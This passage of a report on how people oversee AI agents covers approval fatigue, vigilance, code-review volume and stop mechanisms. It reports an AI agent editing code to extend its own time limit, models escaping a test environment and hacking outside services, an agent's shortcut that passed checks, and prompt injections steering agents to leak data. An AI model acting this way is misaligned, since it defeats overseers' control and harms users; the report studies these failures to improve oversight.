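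Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

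Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The sensitivity figures in the table are calculated from the numbers of requests approved.

| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 1.26 |
| Description and exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s | 1.45 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 1.60 |
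| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s | 1.77 |

Time and information increase together in the first three rows, so the design can't separate their effects. But people given another 20 seconds with the short description could not have learned from it that `report.csv` held raw invoices. The last display contained the same facts as the log, and people decided about five seconds faster with it. They also refused unsafe requests more often, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this difference may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

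Both experiments produced far higher catch rates than Anthropic's, at least partly because bad requests were so common. Half of the requests were bad in one experiment and seven of 18 in the other, and people miss targets more often when they are rare. The participants also had no coding to do. Anthropic's set-up is closer to a developer's ordinary day in both respects.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This can happen without tiredness, since a developer who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that reading them rarely makes a difference. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

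Many prompts give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble. The approval prompt was uninformative in 31 of them, and users had approved everything automatically in 80. The paper gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Yan tested two ways of asking people for approval less often. For one group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

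| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. Those who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People who reviewed every action individually approved 40%. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters separately and their "never" rules blocked some actions before review. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much fatigue, so a company that cuts 200 prompts a day to 20 could still benefit.

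### The vigilance decrement

People doing live monitoring can lose attention even when they don't have to approve anything. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, it jumped twice the usual distance and they had to press a key. In results published in 1948, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and only slightly more than that over the next hour. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented the decline.

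People monitoring for signals tend to detect fewer of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that watchers lose sensitivity mainly when events come quickly and they must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, they mostly become less willing to report a signal. A developer who watches an agent's commands scroll past while trying to remember which database is live faces both conditions for losing sensitivity.

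Monitoring is harder for people who have other tasks to do. In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. A steadily reliable agent may therefore be hardest to supervise for someone who uses the time it saves to do other work.

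The vigilance decrement and approval fatigue involve different tasks. Mackworth's watchers rarely had to respond, but they could miss a signal by looking away for a second. An approval prompt stays on the screen and always needs an answer, so people may start answering automatically. Rest breaks and shorter shifts help with watching, but they would probably help less with approvals if people return to another 50 prompts that are just as harmless and uninformative. Anthropic's testers may have experienced some of both, since longer sessions meant more prompts and more time at the screen.

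### Watching an agent use the web

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested supervision on websites built to manipulate visitors, for instance with a pre-ticked consent box or a confusingly worded question. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings, and could pause to think and skip ahead to reject what the agent was doing, so the task was easier than stopping a live agent.

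Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations on its own and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. Splitting the results along that line gives these simple averages:

| | Person alone avoided the manipulation | Person supervising avoided it |
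|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks Operator had handled unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tasks where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

The agent may have contributed more than its supervisors to the near-perfect result in the first row. In the tasks where the agent needed a decision, people did better supervising the agent than working alone, but they still fell for the manipulation almost half the time.

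Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was looking at, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Some never noticed the alternatives to a product that Operator had selected. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and often missing actions as a result. It helped to stop the agent at the first surprise, such as when it skipped the terms and conditions. People who did this avoided some manipulations they had not recognised. Stopping the agent had no real downside in the experiment, but at work the same habit would interrupt many tasks that were going well.

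*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on planning ahead, but these strategies did not help people as much in correcting the problematic actions that still occurred. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that their judgement was needed at that moment.

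Prevention can reduce harm even when people don't get better at correcting agents. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, agents take 20 problematic actions and people correct half, leaving ten. If planning cuts the number of problematic actions to ten and people still correct half, five remain. Without planning, people would have to correct 75% of the 20 to leave only five. Agreeing on limits beforehand may therefore be easier than training people to react better.

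### How many seconds of warning people need

Driving simulators provide the best measurements of how people take back control from a machine. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself while the driver does something else, such as watching a video, until the system reaches its limits and sounds an alarm. The alarm gives these drivers an advantage over the safety operator in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, who got no useful warning.

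*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, in which an alarm prompts a driver to take control from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the time from the alarm to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%. The time budget is the time from the alarm until the car reaches the situation it can't handle.

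A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average to respond, so a warning based on the average gives them too little time.

In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds' warning to take control decided faster than those given seven, but generally responded worse. A meta-analysis cited by Liang and colleagues also found that longer warning times led to slower takeovers but better driving.

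| Warning | Result |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds, the usual choice in experiments | Drivers had a poor grasp of the situation, and the time may not be enough for most real takeovers |
| 3 to 6 seconds left after the driver's first input | At least 4 seconds were necessary to meet a preset limit on collisions |
| 10 seconds | Acceptable in a study that weighed safety against efficiency |
| 15 or 45 seconds | Older people preferred 45 |
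| Much longer than necessary | Little further gain in safety, and drivers may take the alarm for a false one |

Across the studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a buffer of 6 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the recommended time comes after the driver has begun to act. The right budget also depends on the situation. One study found that seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

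A developer probably needs more time than a driver. Drivers have practised steering and braking for years and can see the road as soon as they look up. A developer who gets an alarm must first find the relevant command, read it and remember what the table it affects is for. The April database deletion took about nine seconds, so even an alarm at its start would have given the developer only roughly as long as these studies recommend for a driver.

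### What a successful intervention requires

People need to recognise the danger while they can still act. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to verify.

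Even a good warning works only if the developer can see some sign of harm. The programmer Simon Willison describes a possible attack in which an agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them also steals data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, so even a developer who reads it carefully has no reason to refuse it. Limiting the agent's access to sensitive data would be a better defence than asking the developer to read commands more carefully.

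People also have to be ready to judge what they see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with basic or better Python skills a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults caused visible test failures, while others stayed hidden because the code passed the tests provided. The results show how briefly a visible failure can keep people alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from just six people. Participants worked at their own pace on finished code, so this was not live supervision.

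Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Frequent users of AI agents had no such advantage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of agents can erode the skills that overseers need, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described for industrial automation in 1983. A company that relies on live intervention may therefore have to let its developers keep doing some of the work themselves.

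Interruptions should be few, but each one also has to show why the action differs from those that went through without a question. Seven of the ten actions that the AI model referred to Yan's participants were overreaching, and participants still approved those seven 46% of the time.

Finally, the warning must leave the person enough time to understand the problem and press a button. An alarm and a stop button might work for an agent that spends 20 minutes copying customer records to the wrong server, but they are a poor defence against a deletion that takes nine seconds. Unlike a car at 130 km/h, an agent can usually wait for a person to think before it runs a command. For fast and irreversible actions, a pause with no time limit is therefore safer than an earlier alarm, provided that the person sees what the command will do and such pauses are rare enough to get careful attention.

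## Records of how people oversee agents in daily use

Organisations can make an agent pause before dangerous actions, but the user often decides how many of those pauses to keep. Usage logs, interviews and fieldwork record what people choose in ordinary work, over longer periods than the experiments cover. Because people pick their own settings and tasks, a difference between two groups of users may come from the people or their tasks rather than from how they oversee the agent.

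### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them in the coding tool Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn takes about 45 seconds. One session can contain many turns, and the approval figures are shares of sessions while the interruption figures are shares of turns.

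Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the logs are also consistent with other explanations. For example, longer turns give people more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns run 1.8 times as long as beginners' turns, the same number of interruptions per minute would account for nearly the whole rise in interruptions.

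Refusing a command also stops the agent, and people who approve each action get many chances to refuse. Users refuse about 3% of prompts on average, so someone who sees three prompts in a turn would refuse at least one in about 9% of turns. Beginners may therefore stop the agent as often as experienced users do, but at the prompt instead of in the middle of the work.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The group excludes people who tried the tool and gave up. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action.

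People often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the person had received enough help to carry on alone. If the shares are the same for experienced users, these users interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

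The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of its stops concerned what the user wanted. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and sought approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. Such questions bring in a person at a useful moment only if the agent can tell when it is uncertain.

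Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which favours reviewing actions afterwards. Still, at that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

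### Single commands and whole plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. An earlier Anthropic post put approvals at 93%. The increase may be due to newer models proposing fewer bad commands or to a change in users, rather than to people becoming less careful.

The approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. These settings probably remove many prompts that people would have approved, so the approval rate would be even higher if everyone saw every prompt.

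One explanation for the contrast is that people think harder about plans. A plan arrives before the work begins, describes the task in ordinary language and needs review once instead of dozens of times. Another explanation is that plans more often deserve rejection. Most commands are harmless steps in work the user has already requested, while a plan can be competent and still not be what the user had in mind. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet.

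A higher share of bad plans can't explain the whole difference. If every plan were bad, and users noticed bad plans only as often as Anthropic's 1,053 testers noticed dangerous commands, they would reject 13.6% of plans, about a third of the actual figure. So users must either spot problems in plans more easily or be more willing to reject a plan. Neither requires more thought. For example, a user who wanted a small repair can take just seconds to reject a plan that rewrites the whole checkout page.

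A researcher could separate the explanations by putting the same flaw in a plan and in a prompt. Half of the participants would see "remove the redundant orders table" as the fourth step of a plan, and the others would see the matching command in a prompt. Recording how long each person looked would show whether people deliberate longer over plans, and including sound plans and commands would show whether people are just more willing to reject plans in general.

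Some flaws in a plan show up only after it has been approved, even if the reviewer was careful. In the July database case, a plan to compare two versions of the database would have looked reasonable and might not have shown the wrong address.

### Serious harm with and without prompts

Anthropic also compared sessions in which people approved actions manually with sessions in auto mode, where an automated check decides whether to allow them. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic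 tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in all sessions. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, each mode would have 63 flagged sessions with serious harm, and the two modes would be equally dangerous. This could happen if a session is more likely to be flagged when the automated check blocks a command, because the extra flagged sessions would contain attempted harm but no actual harm. If the systems flag manual sessions more often than auto mode sessions, the real gap is wider than the published one.

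The users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. People working on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was dangerous, which would raise the harm rate in manual sessions even if approval prevented some harm. A company could find out which mode leads to less harm by assigning the mode at random and counting harm across all sessions.

### What developers say they do

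Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, most of them daily. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, planning the task with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

Most of the developers never actively looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that watching was unnecessary because the developers had divided the work into small tasks during planning, and the agent soon finished each one. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, so people can interrupt without having watched closely. This fits Anthropic's finding that 17% of interruptions occur because the agent is slow, stuck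 or doing too much.

One developer found that an agent corrected halfway through a task failed to get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Stopping an agent quickly therefore helps partly by limiting how much work the developer has to throw away.

Reviewing the result took up most of the discussion. When the code has not yet reached the live product, this is held review and the developer can set the pace. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others saved time with shortcuts that each leave a particular kind of flaw unseen:

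- Some judged the work by the agent's plan, which misses any step where the agent departed from it.
- Some relied on passing tests, which miss whatever the tests don't cover.
- Some skimmed summaries and the names of functions, which can look right when the code inside is wrong.
- Some trusted the agent in unfamiliar programming languages, where they were least able to notice an error.

Developers had reasons to take these shortcuts even without a deadline. They were slow to understand code they hadn't written, and each time the agent repaired something, they felt they had to check everything again because the repair might have changed other parts. If a full review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three attempts, the developer would need an hour to review them all.

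Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most of the developers had generous access to tools. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents handled shorter tasks than they do now. They also rely on what people remember and choose to tell, so they can explain a pattern in the logs but can't show how common it is.

### A right answer by the wrong method

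Fieldwork can show which flaws a particular kind of review would miss. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task required an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed.

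The team found the problem only when it examined how the agent had produced the numbers. Checking the output file for longer would not have helped, because its numbers were close to correct. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

Checking how agents reached an answer can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A person might answer the same question from scratch in less time.

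The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quicker check for a different task, in which the agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so when the two are graphed, one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, there is an error earlier in the analysis, and a glance at the graph can reveal it while there is still time to stop the work.

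Some errors don't show up in the graph. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. To find the error, a reviewer has to know that the two languages differ and have time to check how the files line up.

Passi and Singh also discuss "steering", the limits and guidance that people give an agent before it starts. People can use it to prevent only the errors they anticipate, for instance by telling the agent to calculate each fly's average separately. Nobody at the laboratory had expected one fly to represent the group.

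### Three months of reading chat logs

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who had a light weekly quota and could choose when to review, but the work became tiresome. One tutor no longer wanted to read the conversations, and the group mentioned the task less and less at their weekly meetings. The tutors were also unsure what they were looking for. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. More time per conversation wouldn't have fixed this, because the tutors lacked a shared standard for judging the assistant.

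After two months, Faas and colleagues changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another and receive comments on their feedback. Tutors liked the filter because it let them concentrate on more interesting cases. After the changes, all but one rated their sense of mastering the task higher, but they still doubted that their feedback made a difference.

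The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not the errors they caught. A filter that makes reviewing more interesting can miss serious mistakes, because some may be in dull conversations that nobody chooses to read. An organisation could let reviewers pick most of their items and assign the rest at random. The random items would also show how many flaws the reviewers' own choices miss.

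### More code than reviewers can read

Removing interruptions can move the work of oversight to a later stage. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). These users chose the mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase, but somebody has to review the extra code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total volume had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times.

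| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but by the end was approving roughly twice as many without comment as at the start. Reviewers seem to have kept up their most careful work and handled the extra volume with quick approvals.

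The pressure came from the number of changes waiting and a public target for the number of changes merged into the shared code. There was no time limit on each review. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable setting for AI, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. The increase in review work is more widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 surveyed reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

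Here too, differences between people can look like effects of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. But weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The heaviest users of automation had under 30% of their changes reviewed, but their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

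Automated reviewers don't necessarily relieve the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the claim that AI review removes the difficulties with volume. Interviews suggested that people adopt AI review because they already have too much to read. In the paper's survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests most needed their attention.

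### What reverts leave out

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues call such measures coarse, and the measures are a poor guide to how many flaws the reviewers missed.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change, so an undiscovered security hole produces no revert. If other work already depends on the faulty code, repairing it may be easier than removing it, and coding agents reduce the work of repairing it. The number of AI-written changes also rose most steeply near the end of the study, which left less time for their faults to appear. Because the total had tripled, a constant share still meant about three times as many reverted changes.

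A stable revert rate can also hide a large drop in the catch rate. Suppose 5% of changes are flawed and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 2% of all changes are flawed and get through. If AI then halves the share of flawed changes to 2.5% and reviewers catch only 20% of them, 2% of all changes are still flawed and get through. The product is no worse, but the company now depends much more on the AI. If the agents start making more mistakes, or a different kind of mistake, the reviewers will stop few of them.

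An audit would measure this better. The company could draw random samples of changes that received written comments, silent approval or no human review, and have experts examine them without a quota. It would also have to assign some comparable changes at random to careful or quick review, because reviewers probably give more attention to risky changes, which would bias a simple comparison of the flaws in each group.

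### How long people will wait for an agent

Held review is practical only if the work can wait. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 53 deployed systems with response-time data, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work asynchronously, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five needed immediate responses, for example in voice conversations.

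Builders could accept these delays because the agents were still much faster than people doing the same work. One agent prepared insurance approval requests for doctors. If such a request used to take a day, a ten-minute review of the agent's draft would use only a small part of the time saved.

The survey's respondents reported how long an agent may take to respond, not how long its work may wait for a reviewer. A system that is allowed five minutes to respond has time for a one-minute review if the reviewer is free, but not if 20 other items are ahead in the queue. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks and built fairly cautious systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Even so, the results are evidence against the assumption that agents generally need instant approval. A company can determine how long each task's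 result can wait and fit the review into that time.

### Stopping fast and investigating slowly

When there is no time to fully review a running system, an organisation can stop it first and work out what went wrong afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode does this on a small scale. According to Anthropic, an automated check blocks risky actions, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process. A person can then examine the record while the agent is stopped.

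OpenAI uses the same principle for training its models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. The system would be too slow to stop a nine-second deletion, and is better suited to harm that builds up over minutes or hours, such as a model exploring a network it shouldn't be able to reach.

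The investigation can take much longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In mid-August, the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

A person needs less evidence to order a stop than to reach a final verdict. If p is the probability that a run is harmful, H the further harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of halting a harmless run, stopping is worthwhile when:

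p > C / (C + H)

If the harm from letting a system continue (H) is 99 times the loss from a needless halt (C), a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify stopping it. Most stops would then be false alarms, which is acceptable as long as each one is short. If a long investigation makes the loss from a halt 20 times larger, the threshold rises to about 17%. Organisations that want people to stop systems on slight suspicion therefore need a quick way to clear and restart the harmless ones.

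The agent also must not be able to change the stop. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Even a well-designed stop works only if people can recognise trouble. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because approval fatigue and skills lost through long use of agents leave a person poorly prepared to step in when something unusual happens.

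Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward confident, simplified accounts, which make careful review even harder. This feedback loop is a prediction from how such training works, and they don't present measurements of it from a deployed agent.

The usage records suggest that experienced people may oversee agents more selectively. They stop approving routine steps and save their attention for moments when it matters. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of such active monitoring and argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. The company that He and colleagues studied offers limited support too. Its reviewers commented on as many changes a month as before, but the total number of changes grew, so their careful work covered a smaller share.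 That looks more like a shortage of time than a loss of ability, although a count of comments doesn't measure their quality.

But more interruptions don't prove good judgement. The same two trends would also appear in the logs if worn-down users switched off the prompts, stopped following the work and interrupted only after something had visibly gone wrong. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents were no better at fixing hidden faults, which suggests that experience with agents alone doesn't make people good overseers.

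Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of the evidence they cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, so it bears more directly on lost practice than on any harm from reviewing.

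Fatigue and lost skill need different remedies, because rest helps with fatigue but doesn't restore skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, regular work without AI, and planted errors to show when a reviewer needs a break or retraining. They also suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, though they warn that employers could misuse this monitoring to judge staff.

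Planted errors could also help decide between the two accounts. Anthropic says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a company could observe heavy use within a few months. It would have to follow the same people, plant both trivial and serious flaws in the work they review, and test the reviewers both when rested and at the end of a long session. If people become more selective, they should miss more of the trivial flaws but keep catching the serious ones. If they lose skill, they should miss more of the serious flaws even when rested.

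## Field studies and accident reports from other professions

Usage records are of little help in studying how deadlines affect judgement, because most people who oversee AI agents choose their own pace. In some older professions, employers set the time allowed for each case and change it for reasons unrelated to the case. For example, the US Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners less time per application with each promotion.

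### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

Patent examination is a form of held review, since an invention gets no patent until an examiner has approved it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. They can give one case more time than another, but the patent office checks every two weeks whether they have met their quota.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. They matched these to about 9,000 examiners and their pay grades. In artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours per application and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4. For simple tools, the same grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

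By law, a patent examiner who can't set out a reason for refusal must grant the patent. Refusals for obviousness take the longest to prepare, because the examiner has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected time pressure to lead to extra grants rather than mistakes in both directions.

Senior examiners differ from junior ones in more than their time allowance, so a simple comparison between grades would be misleading. In simplified form, Frakes and Wasserman estimated:

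chance of a grant = examiner's usual level + effect of the year + effect of the grade + effect of experience

The first term means the model compares each examiner with the same person at other grades, so an examiner who is lenient throughout a career doesn't distort the result. Experience is harder to separate because an examiner's start date and the current year together determine it. Frakes and Wasserman addressed this by grouping experience into two-year blocks. The table gives the results with and without this adjustment.

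| Pay grade | Hours per application (artificial intelligence) | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Same, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Across all grades, examiners granted 68% of applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large.

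The timing of the changes makes it more likely that the shorter allowance caused them. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and later fell, whereas they would have kept rising between promotions if examiners simply became more lenient with age. After more than eight years at GS-14, the rate was over five points lower than just after the promotion. Pay rises within a grade, which leave examiners' hours unchanged, did not push grant rates up. The applications did not seem to change either. Supervisors assign them more or less at random within a technical group, and examiners were no more likely after a promotion to receive inventions already filed in Europe or Japan.

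The later fall in grant rates suggests that examiners learn to find grounds for refusal in the time they have, much as the students in the gambling experiment adapted to a 15-second limit. However, the examiners took years to adapt, and their next promotion cut their time again.

Several signs suggest that the extra patents were weak. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by five percentage points. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. Some owners also applied in Europe and Japan, and on average 44% of their inventions received patents from both offices. The rate was seven percentage points lower for inventions granted patents at GS-14. The two foreign offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

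A seven-point fall in the average implies a much bigger gap between the extra patents and the rest. If a fifth of the patents granted at GS-14 are ones the same examiners would have refused at GS-7, and the other four-fifths are as good as before, that fifth's success rate abroad must be about 35 points lower than the rest's.

The main rival explanation is lighter supervision, because examiners gain authority to sign their own decisions at the last two steps in the table. But grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions that brought no such authority. Lighter supervision also doesn't easily explain why examiners cut back most on the slowest kind of rejection, or why their grant rates later fell. Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors may informally relax their checks at every promotion, which would explain some of the effect.

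IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) objects to the "bad patents" premise in a later paper by the same researchers. That premise is needed to call the extra grants mistakes, but not to show that grant rates rose. The foreign decisions support calling the extra grants mistakes, but they don't prove that any particular patent is invalid.

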